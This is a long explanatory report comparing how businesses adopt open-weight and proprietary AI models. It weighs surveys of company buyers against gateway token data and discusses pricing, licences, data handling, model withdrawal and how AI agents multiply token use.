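# Open-weight and proprietary AI models in business: which is gaining, and why

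## What open-weight models are and how companies buy AI

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, under a licence that may carry conditions. Only the developer of a proprietary model and its cloud partners hold the parameters, and they sell access to the model. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are proprietary. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Many businesses use both kinds. Analysts disagree about which kind is gaining, partly because surveys of companies in 2025 and records of model use in 2026 support opposite conclusions.

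### What a company holds when it holds the weights

A language model is a network of simple calculations arranged in layers. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the network reproduces the patterns in a very large body of text. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* explains that using the model requires only the weights and the architecture (the plan of the network), so the training text is no longer needed.

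The weights are therefore large but ordinary files. The download for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A company with a copy can run the model on machines it chooses, so it does not have to send its prompts to the developer. Its engineers can examine the weights and repeat a test a year later knowing that nobody has changed the model.

They can also modify it through post-training, which is further training of an already trained model to change its behaviour or fit it to particular work. DeepSeek had trained its R1 model to follow Chinese content rules, and the model refused questions about Tiananmen Square. Perplexity, an American search company, trained R1 further to remove or reduce that bias. Some proprietary developers have sold limited post-training as a service, but the altered model stays on the developer's machines and the developer decides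 what changes to allow. Scott Logic considers a change like Perplexity's impossible with a closed model, which is slightly too strong as a general rule.

The last advantage is permanence. A company with a copy of the weights can keep running the same version for as long as it has the hardware. Proprietary developers retire old models to free machines for new ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was retired on 30 November 2026. A company that had built and tested a product around it had two months to switch to another model.

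### Open weights and open source

"Open-weight" and "open-source" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires a developer to publish the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

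Hardly any well-known model meets the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe. Mozilla prints the OSI's ten-point definition beside this result, which can mislead, because those ten points are the older definition for software and none of them mentions training data. The data requirement comes from the separate AI definition, which the OSI wrote because point two of the software definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and it was unclear what that form is for an AI system. A model can therefore carry an approved open-source licence and still fail the AI definition. Some models are fully open. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and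 training code together.

The missing data matters more to some buyers than to others. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without data and code, the original developer's choices become everyone's defaults, and users may be unable to audit or secure the model fully. This matters to a bank that has to explain to a regulator what a model learned from. But sellers of proprietary models will not give the bank that information either, so the missing data is seldom a reason to prefer their models.

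Open-weight licences differ in how much they restrict commercial use. DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 carry the short, permissive MIT licence. Meta's Llama 2 was free for commercial use except by companies with 700 million or more monthly users, which had to ask for a special licence. Moonshot required large commercial users of Kimi K2 to display the model's name, as Willison noted, and its licence for Kimi K3 restricts commercial inference above $20 million a year in revenue.

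### Five ways to get a model

Many office workers use AI through a seat subscription. The employer pays a fee per person for a product such as ChatGPT Enterprise, and staff use the developer's own applications. A company that wants AI inside its own software can pay to use the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive text back. It can also buy a proprietary model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft, alongside the storage and computing it already rents there.

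Open-weight models add two more routes. Hosted open-weight inference means renting an open-weight model by the token from a company that runs it on its own machines. The host may be the model's developer or an unrelated company. DeepSeek's V4 Flash model cost $0.44 per million input tokens at busy hours in September 2026, according to the company's *Models & Pricing*. Doubleword, an independent host, lists the same version at $0.09. Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on hardware that the user controls, whether owned or rented.

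A token is the unit of text by which providers price model use, roughly a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates it to about three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens are what the customer sends. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they usually cost several times more. Cached input tokens are text that the provider processed for an earlier request and stored for reuse, and they are steeply discounted. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million and 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million. The session costs about 71 cents, including a small charge for running time, or about 53 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. The discount matters most for AI agents, which are programs that resend much of the same text at every step of a long task.

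| Way of buying | Who sees the data | Who pays for idle machines | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat subscription | The developer | The developer, though the buyer pays for unused seats | The developer |
| Developer's API | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Proprietary model through a cloud | The cloud company or the developer, depending on which runs the service | Whichever runs the service | The cloud company or the developer |
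| Hosted open-weight inference | The host | The host | The host, but the buyer can take the same model elsewhere |
| Self-hosting | The company itself | The company itself | Nobody, once the company has the files |

A provider that receives a company's data does not necessarily train its models on it. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and qualifying API customers can have it keep none of their data. With seat subscriptions, OpenAI saves chats until the user deletes them, unless the owner of an Enterprise workspace sets a limit of at least 90 days. For Claude Fable, its most capable generally available line, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers.

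Cloud products with similar names can handle customer data differently. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs a copy of the model in accounts that the model's developer cannot access, so the developer sees neither prompts nor answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. For the Fable models, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have staff review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data, although customers pay through Amazon. These terms can change quickly. When Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, Securosis, a security research firm, found that Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their data with Anthropic. AWS has since dropped that condition.

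Data residency is a requirement to store or process data within a given territory. Data sovereignty is control over whose laws and decisions apply to the data, wherever it is stored. An American provider with servers in Germany can satisfy a European residency rule and still be subject to American orders to hand over data.

A processor costs nearly as much when idle as when busy. A customer who pays by the token doesn't pay directly for idle time, but the provider has to recover that cost in its prices. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours, presumably to fill machines that would otherwise sit unused. A self-hosting company bears the whole cost of idle time, and the machines are sizeable. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells hosted inference and so has an interest in the answer, puts the practical minimum for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at a server with eight graphics processors.

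Who can withdraw a model became an urgent question in June 2026. Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the model off for all customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers who bought the model through a cloud lost access too. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), it disappeared from Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at the same time. Fable 5 returned at the end of the month, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The order also took away Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic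 offers only to approved partners, but did not affect Anthropic's other models.

Hosts of open-weight models withdraw them too, sometimes with less notice than Anthropic gives. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days. Buyers are protected because they can switch to another host. By October 2026 DeepSeek had retired V4 Flash from its own service, but Yotta Labs was still renting it out. A company that runs the model itself doesn't depend on any host, though a government could still ban the model. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

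### From Llama to Kimi K3

The present competition began in February 2023, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave academics access to the weights of its language model, Llama, and they leaked within about a week. Later that year Meta licensed Llama 2 for most commercial use. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests at about one-thirtieth of the price, according to Scott Logic. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, then lost around $600 billion of market value in a day.

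Business use did not keep pace with downloads and attention. Surveys during 2025 showed open-weight models losing ground in companies, and Scott Logic describes their commercial adoption as still very limited at the start of 2026. Stronger releases followed that year. DeepSeek (2026) dates V4 to 24 April, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists its weights under the MIT licence. Z.ai released GLM 5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, in June, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, in late July. Scott Logic concluded that the gap to proprietary models had closed entirely, but Mozilla still measured a capability lag of a little over four months between a proprietary model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

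Much of the evidence on use comes from gateways, services that pass a customer's requests to many models and record which ones handled them. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 7% of tokens in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 on the gateway of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Figures that the Open Source Initiative takes from Mozilla's first report put open-weight models at 20% of all tokens (their token share) but only 4% of revenue (their spend share).

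Open-weight models' share of usage can differ from their share of spending within a single business. Suppose a firm uses 100 million tokens a month from a proprietary model at an average of $10 per million. A year later it uses 200 million a month at the same price. It has also adopted routing, which automatically chooses a model for each task based on difficulty, price or data sensitivity, and which sends another 300 million tokens of simple work a month to an open-weight model at 50 cents per million. Open-weight models now account for 60% of the firm's tokens and 7% of its spending on models. The proprietary developer's revenue from the firm has doubled, and a survey of firms' main suppliers would record no change. Whether open-weight models are winning or losing in business therefore depends on what is measured, how it is measured, and which competitors they are compared with.

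## The case that open weights have peaked in companies

Most of the evidence that open-weight models have peaked in business comes from three surveys of company buyers, conducted between mid-2025 and January 2026. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, ran two of them with outside help, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another venture firm, published the third. Both firms have a stake in the answer, since Menlo invests in Anthropic and a16z invests in OpenAI. Menlo wrote that adoption had flattened and a16z wrote of an "emerging oligopoly", but neither said that open weights had peaked. Together, their findings make a fairly complete case that open-weight models would remain a small and shrinking part of what companies use.

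### How the argument runs

The first argument is that companies buy the best performance they can get. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that teams building software on top of AI models consistently chose the strongest models over cheaper and faster ones. When a developer released a better model, customers switched within weeks. One month after Anthropic released Claude 4, 45% of its users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using the older Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%. Menlo concluded that buyers save little when an existing model becomes ten times cheaper, because they have already moved to a newer one. This is plausible for work such as programming, where the model may cost little compared with the salary of the person using it.

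Proprietary models are also ahead. In mid-2025 Menlo put open-weight models nine to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones. If that gap persists, a buyer who wants the best model will always choose a proprietary one, however quickly open-weight models improve. *What comes next with open models*, an early 2026 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, predicted that the two kinds would move further apart. It expected proprietary models to make large gains that year in directions open ones were unlikely to follow, because broadening a model's abilities without losing quality is extremely expensive.

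Buyers seldom change supplier, either. Over the previous year, 66% of Menlo's respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had switched providers. Menlo described switching as relatively easy but increasingly rare. An open-weight model that only matched proprietary models would win few customers, since buyers would have little reason to leave a supplier that already served them well.

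The remaining premise is that companies prefer finished products to systems they build themselves. Menlo's year-end report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimated that companies bought 53% of their AI systems in 2024 and 76% in 2025, and built the rest. The freedom to modify a model is worth most to a company that builds its own AI software. A company that buys a finished coding assistant or legal tool usually leaves the choice of model to the seller. On this argument, open weights keep the customers with unusual engineering skill or with data that cannot leave the premises, but the rest of the market grows faster.

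### What Menlo measured

People who cite the decline usually quote Menlo Ventures' figures for open-weight share, which fell from 19% in late 2024 to 13% in mid-2025 and 11% at the end of 2025. Menlo published a newer edition, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, on 3 November 2026. The surveys since mid-2025 differ in whom Menlo asked and what it counted.

| Survey date | People surveyed | Open-weight share | What the share counts |
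|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 150, at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at startups with at least $5 million in venture funding | 13% | AI workloads in production |
| November 2025 | 495, at US companies | 11% | Estimated spending, worked out from workloads |
| September 2026 | About 400, at US companies | 19% and 4% | Tokens and spending, respectively |

In both 2025 surveys, respondents reported what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers toward companies with larger applications. In the mid-2025 results, Meta's Llama accounted for 9% of workloads and DeepSeek for 1%.

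Menlo attributed the low share to open-weight models' weaker performance than proprietary models, the technical difficulty of running them, and large companies' reluctance to use APIs from Chinese developers, who had made many of the best recent open-weight models. It also said that Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed in real use. One respondent had started trial projects with Llama and DeepSeek, then moved all production work to proprietary models because the open ones could not keep up.

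By the end of the year, Llama was still the most widely used open-weight model in large companies, but Meta had released no major version since April. Tully and colleagues cited this as a cause of the fall in open-weight share from 19% to 11%. Chinese models together made up only 1% of all use, about a tenth of the open-weight share.

The three figures are not directly comparable. The mid-2025 shares measure use, "not spend", according to a note in the report, while the end-of-year shares are based on dollar estimates that Menlo derived from workloads and checked against published financial results where it could. Open-weight models are cheaper, so switching from use to estimated spending would lower their share even if nobody had changed models. The sample changed too, and with only 150 respondents, weighted by size, a few large companies could have moved the mid-2025 result by several points.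 Menlo itself called the fall from 19% to 13% slight. The surveys are good evidence that open-weight models had a small share of company use in 2025 and were not gaining, but weaker evidence of how far the share fell.

Menlo's investment in Anthropic is a reason for caution, particularly about Anthropic's lead over other proprietary developers. However, Menlo also has an interest in the success of open-weight models, because it backs OpenRouter, a gateway through which many developers use them.

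### The a16z survey

The a16z survey covered only very large companies. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Every company had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and 88% had more than $1 billion. Wang, Kahl and Xu rejected the prediction that having many open and closed models would even out the competition. OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%, and OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models.

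The executives expected little change. They expected OpenAI to take 53% of their model spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder, a news site that reproduced a16z's charts. That would leave 11% for all other developers combined, open or proprietary.

Over a third of the companies preferred proprietary models, and a16z found that this preference had grown steadily since March 2024. The executives cited the pace of improvement and a shortage of AI staff. To a16z's surprise, they also cited data security, although control over data is one of the usual reasons for choosing open weights. They reported that the total costs of using open-weight and proprietary models were converging. Startups often used open-weight models they had trained further, according to Wang and colleagues, while large companies had turned to better prompts and routing.

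The firm disclosed its OpenAI investment and warned that its sample was not random and might over-represent companies advanced in AI. "Over a third" is also only modest support for the claim that the market has settled, since a majority may have had no preference for proprietary models.

The two firms disagree about which developer leads, and each has invested in the one it ranks first. Menlo estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of company spending on model APIs and OpenAI 27%, whereas a16z gave OpenAI more than half of model spending two months later. Differences between the samples may explain much of this, because a16z left out AI coding startups, which buy a great deal from Anthropic. Still, when estimates of one developer's share differ by a factor of two, a change of a few points in the open-weight share deserves little confidence. Both surveys do find that the three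 largest proprietary developers take nearly nine-tenths of the money, so that finding holds whichever survey one trusts.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

Many articles give the three developers' combined share as 88%. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), published in September, uses this figure for their share of API use among US companies. It credits Menlo's year-end report, where 88% is the sum of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The article therefore repeats Menlo's estimate, which was about nine months old by September, and does not separately confirm it.

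The article also presents the figure as a share of use, as does one sentence in Menlo's report, but Menlo's note on method describes the three underlying shares as approximate dollar shares. A reader could easily conclude that three companies process 88% of the work, when the estimate is closer to 88% of spending.

Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the Forum article, cites the 88% as a dangerous concentration that open-weight models could relieve, not as evidence that open weights have peaked. Kostanyan works at Reflection, an AI company that signed an open letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. Supporters and opponents of open weights are thus relying on the same survey. Menlo's newer estimate for the same three developers is higher, at 95% of API spending (55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google).

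### Which premises held

The claim that companies buy performance was partly right in 2025, but Menlo's main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Anthropic charged the same price per token for Sonnet 4 as for Sonnet 3.5, so customers' decisions to upgrade are weak evidence of whether they would pay several times more for a better model. When Menlo asked companies in 2024 why they changed models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024).

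The a16z results also suggest that many companies stop looking once they have a model that is good enough. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time, but only 46% of OpenAI's were using GPT-5.2. Many of the others had kept older OpenAI models because they still worked well enough. A company content with an older proprietary model could in principle be content with an open-weight model of similar quality, but in 2025 it had little reason to switch. Larger bills may change that. In September, 23% of organisations in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) named the price per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% in August, though a jump that large in one month is probably partly noise.

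Proprietary models led open-weight ones in 2025 and still did in late 2026, although Mozilla's later estimate of the lead, a little over four months, is much shorter than Menlo's nine to 12 months. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) compared scores on a public chatbot ranking and found that open-weight and proprietary models scored about the same for nearly a year after DeepSeek's R1, until GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 put proprietary models ahead again.

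Loyalty to suppliers is a weaker barrier than the 11% suggests. Menlo asked whether teams had changed provider, which leaves out companies that kept their old provider and added a new one. Additions were common, with 81% of a16z's companies testing or using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

Growth in total use matters even more, because a supplier's share can swing widely while few customers leave if most new work goes to a different supplier. Menlo estimates that Google's share of company spending rose from 7% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, then fell to 9% in 2026. Menlo's 2026 figures also imply that companies' total token use grew about thirteenfold in a year. Even if every task from the first year had stayed with the same model at the same volume, those tasks would make up only about 8% of the later total. An open-weight developer can therefore gain a large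 share of such a market without taking existing work from anyone.

Some companies did move existing work to open-weight models. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes two. Lindy, a 25-person AI startup in San Francisco, had been spending more each month on model use than on its staff. In June 2026 it changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4 and reported a 95% fall in inference costs, with about the same success rate and slightly slower responses. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half while token use kept growing.

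Both are technology companies with unusually strong reasons or skills to switch. In August, Tunguz (2026) still saw large companies standardising on one or two named suppliers and buying products with a default model built in. The loyalty premise may well hold for an insurer with a three-year contract but not for a software company whose engineers can switch models by changing a setting.

The shift towards finished products is the best-documented premise, and a16z saw it too. But it does not favour proprietary models as clearly as the argument assumes, because a seller can build a product on open weights. Tully and colleagues noted that Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for features its customers use, and that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had built an internal model on Qwen. A company that buys Cursor's tools may not know that it is using an open-weight model. VentureBeat found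 that 27% of the organisations that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Surveys of buyers therefore probably miss some open-weight use, though nobody has measured how much.

The decline in 2025 depended heavily on Llama, which accounted for nine of the 13 percentage points that open-weight models held in the middle of that year. When Meta stalled, the strongest alternatives were Chinese, and large companies were wary of them. The argument that open weights had peaked depended partly on that wariness lasting, but it faded within a year. In Menlo's September 2026 survey, Chinese models took 89% of US companies' spending on open-weight models. Kimi had 61%, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, while Llama had 7%.

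So another company made a successor to Llama before Meta did. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reported in October that Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. That was too late to affect Menlo's survey. The fall to 11% largely reflected one developer's bad year, and it was a poor basis for predicting what companies would do once they had better open-weight models.

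### The argument in late 2026

In Menlo's 2026 survey, open-weight models' share of the surveyed companies' tokens rose from 11% to 19% between September 2025 and September 2026, which is evidence against a peak. Their share of the companies' spending on models fell from 6% to 4% over the same period, which is the best remaining evidence for one. The polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 US decision-makers for the survey between 8 and 26 September, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article for China's *National Business Daily*. Together, these decision-makers controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026).

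Prices account for the difference. The average price of open-weight tokens fell by about two-thirds over the year, to $0.13 per million, while proprietary tokens averaged about $0.70. At those prices, open-weight models' 19% share of tokens is roughly 4% of spending. Vercel (2026) reports that open-weight models made up 29% of tokens on its gateway in June and just under 4% of spending.

Spending on open-weight models still rose. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), cites Menlo's finding that companies used 22.5 times as many open-weight tokens as a year earlier and 12.1 times as many proprietary ones. Since the open-weight price fell to about a third of its earlier level, spending on open-weight models must have grown almost sevenfold, though spending on proprietary models grew faster.

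These results also cast doubt on the most quoted number from 2025, Menlo's estimate of an 11% open-weight share. The earlier report presented this as a share of spending, but the new edition puts the open-weight share in September 2025 at 6% of spending and 11% of use. The two 11% figures may be separate estimates that happen to match. If they are the same estimate, the earlier figure was a share of use, and that share has since returned to its late-2024 level of 19%, although Menlo counted workloads then and tokens now.

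Company spending data also point to a small but growing group of buyers. Among customers of Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software, 6.1% of businesses with any AI spending paid for a platform that serves open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026).

Menlo no longer supports the view that open weights have peaked in companies, if it ever did. In its 2026 report, Menlo expects "significant further growth" for open-weight models. It summarizes the market as "For now, money follows capability", and "for now" suggests that this could change. Menlo's partner Deedy Das told reporters that the strongest models were taking the great majority of company spending and were extremely hard to build, but that no developer's lead was permanent.

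A narrower version of the argument, about revenue, has survived. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analyst note from July, holds that buyers do not want cheap tokens. An AI agent may take many steps and fail several times before it completes a task, so buyers can tell almost nothing about the cost of the result from the price of each token. Agents now generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to Menlo. If companies give their most valuable work to agents, they have good reason to pay more for the model that fails least. Open-weight models would then handle a growing volume of easier work, at prices that competition between hosts keeps pushing down. Their share of tokens could keep rising for years while their share of spending stayed at 4% or fell further.

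This version fits the 2026 figures, and it would be wrong if the open-weight share of spending began to climb. But it is mainly a claim about who earns money from AI, and share of revenue is a poor measure of how much open weights matter to the companies that buy models. Patience argues that open-weight models can limit what proprietary developers charge without winning much of the market. For example, a company that got a discount from Anthropic by threatening to move to Kimi would appear in Menlo's survey as an Anthropic customer.

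## The case that open weights are winning companies over

Supporters of open-weight models argue that most business tasks do not need the best model, and they rarely claim that open-weight models are better than proprietary ones. They also argue that companies running AI agents will choose largely on price because agents use so many tokens, and that customers can switch suppliers when the same weights are available elsewhere. If they are right, open-weight models will do most of the work that companies give to AI, even if proprietary developers keep earning most of the money.

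### Good enough, and free to leave

Lorica (2026) set out the argument in September in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*. Lorica, who publishes the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, admits to a bias toward open source. Lorica watched Linux, a free operating system, displace the commercial system Solaris during the dot-com era, and suspects that open AI models will displace proprietary ones in the same way.

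Many business tasks have a fixed standard. Once an open-weight model can copy dates and amounts from invoices into a database accurately enough, for example, a stronger proprietary model adds little. Proprietary developers could therefore keep their lead on difficult work and still lose more of these tasks with every open-weight release. Mozilla goes further, claiming that either kind of model can do a job of less than eight hours. That is too generous, because the estimate comes from the length of task that a model completes half the time. A company that needs the right result nine times in ten would have to set a much lower limit.

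Savings also grow with volume. Lorica cites a comparison in which an open-weight model performed nearly as well as two Anthropic models at about a fifth of the cost per completed task. Lorica expects competition between hosts to make inference almost a commodity.

Companies also want control. Lorica points out that a proprietary developer can raise its prices, retire a model or start competing with its own customers. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, interviewed Fitz Nowlan, a vice-president at the software company SmartBear, who said one reason to consider open-weight models is the risk that an AI developer might launch a rival product. Rajeev Singh, chief executive of the work-management company Smartsheet, described open-weight models as a hedge against volatile token prices. Even a company that never switches can benefit if the threat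 to leave wins it a discount.

Lorica's remaining reason is that cloud companies, chipmakers and makers of AI applications have an incentive to invest in future models, because they earn money when capable models are widely available. This is the weakest of the six reasons. A cloud company benefits from a free model whether or not it helped pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the funding to others. The comparison with Linux has a similar problem. Programmers at many firms could improve Linux a little at a time, whereas a competitive AI model needs a single developer to fund a very large training budget, and then another for its successor.

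Lorica concedes that open-weight models might end up like Android, with most of the users, and proprietary models like Apple's iOS, with most of the profit. That is close to the argument that open weights have peaked when judged by revenue. The two camps disagree less about what the market will probably look like than about whether doing a large share of the work, without earning much of the money, counts as winning.

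### Token share on three gateways

Lorica's evidence that the shift has begun comes from Vercel's gateway. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June and 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The share reached 56% in August, the first month in which open-weight models processed most of the tokens, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). *Vercel-Index* (2026), a notice dated 19 October from the German technology news site heise online, reports that the share then passed 70%. That figure is probably for September, since Vercel publishes each month's figures in the following month or later.

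Kitson gives the April share as 13%, so Vercel seems to have revised its early figures, though not by enough to affect the trend. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) explains that the share covers only four developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It therefore leaves out some open-weight use, such as Llama, or Kimi rented from an independent host.

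OpenRouter recorded a similar rise from a higher starting point. Its *State of AI, 2026* covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the week of 1 December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later.

The third series comes from Databricks, which sells data-management and AI software to businesses. More than 10,000 organisations use its Unity Gateway, according to *IA en entreprise* (2026), an article in the French technology publication Le Monde Informatique. Open-weight models' share of tokens on the gateway rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November. Databricks counts only tokens sent to models on its own service, so the series leaves out requests that the gateway passes to outside providers.

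| Gateway | Tokens counted | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | All tokens on the gateway; only four developers count as open-weight | 11% in April 2026, 29% in June, 36% in July, 56% in August, over 70% by mid-October |
| OpenRouter | All tokens on the platform | 31% in the week of 1 December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026, 78% in the week of 23 November |
| Databricks | Tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts | 7.3% in July 2026, about 33% in September, 30.9% in early November |

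None of the three gateways has a representative sample of companies, and proprietary models still accounted for most spending on Vercel and OpenRouter. But the gateways have different customers, and all three recorded a large rise in open-weight use within a few months, so one company's counting method or one large customer is unlikely to explain it.

Open-weight models gained their majority mostly by taking a larger part of the new work, and proprietary use also grew. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Based on their shares of those totals, weekly open-weight use grew about 117-fold, from about 1.7 trillion tokens to 195 trillion, while proprietary use grew about 15-fold, from 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion.

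### How agents multiplied the tokens

Much of that new work came from AI agents. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each time an agent has to resend the original instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps. Each request is therefore longer than the one before.

The total number of tokens grows much faster than the number of requests in a conversation. Suppose each request adds 1,000 tokens of new material to what came before, so the first contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the third 3,000. A conversation of six requests uses 21,000 tokens, an average of 3,500 per request. A conversation of 112 requests has about 19 times as many requests but uses about 300 times as many tokens, roughly 6.3 million, or an average of 56,500 per request.

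Those lengths are the averages OpenRouter found in October 2026, when customers it classed as agents took 112 turns per conversation and those it classed as human took six. The average human request carried about 3,500 tokens, as in the example. The average agent request carried 86,200, well above the example's, presumably because agents read whole files and long outputs from other programs. Input made up 99% of the tokens agents used.

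OpenRouter cannot see who is behind a request, so it labels API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, as human or agent. It uses seven signals, such as how often a key calls outside tools and how quickly one request follows another. A person may be closely supervising a key labeled as an agent. Still, agent keys used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 1% for human keys. Agent keys sent 19% of the platform's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, when they made only 21% of the requests. Vercel saw the same imbalance in May, according to Host Hunters' *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, which reproduces one of Vercel's indexes. Just under a quarter of requests ended with a tool call, but these carried well over half of all tokens.

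This is why supporters of open weights expect price to decide which models companies use. An agent's conversation of 112 requests at 86,200 tokens each comes to about 9.7 million tokens. At the average prices in Menlo's 2026 survey, that would cost about $6.80 on proprietary models and $1.25 on open-weight ones. A six-request human conversation would cost about 1.5 cents on proprietary models and 0.25 cents on open-weight ones. That one-cent saving is too small to matter to an employee asking a chatbot for help, but a company that runs thousands of agent conversations a day would save about $5.50 on each.

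Real bills depend heavily on caching, however. An uncached input token costs OpenRouter's customers nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much. Good caching therefore removes a large part of an agent's cost, and proprietary developers offer it too. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026. *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), from Phoenix's technology desk (凤凰网科技), reports OpenRouter's estimate that caching accounted for 33% of the fall and customers' moves to cheaper open-weight models for 28%. Buyers were clearly trying to spend less per token, but switching to open weights was only one way they did so.

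Agents also came before the surge in open-weight use. They overtook human users on OpenRouter in the first week of February 2026, when only a few developers had models that could work well on their own for long. If proprietary models had remained the only ones able to do this work, more agents would have meant more tokens for them. The open-weight share rose once newer open-weight models could do the work too and agents switched to them in large numbers. In November, users other than agents sent 21% of the platform's tokens. Even if all of those tokens went to open-weight models, at least about two-thirds of the agents' tokens must also have gone to them to produce the 73% share in the week of 9 November.

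### Which models grew, and whether the use lasts

DeepSeek accounts for more of the growth than any other developer. Over the year it had 46% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, where seven of the ten largest open-weight developers are Chinese, according to 凤凰网科技. On Vercel's gateway, its share of all tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter in July. Its cheapest model, V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens, 70% more than the next most-used model.

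Most of the share DeepSeek gained on that gateway came from Google. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, partly because an unusual surge in April had ended. Anthropic's slipped only from 32% in June to 30% in July. The change was largest in consumer products such as personal assistants, where Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in a month and DeepSeek's more than tripled. In its first months of rapid growth, DeepSeek mainly replaced another inexpensive supplier, and much of the work was for consumer applications. That fits the argument about price, but it is weak evidence that companies were giving up the strongest proprietary models.

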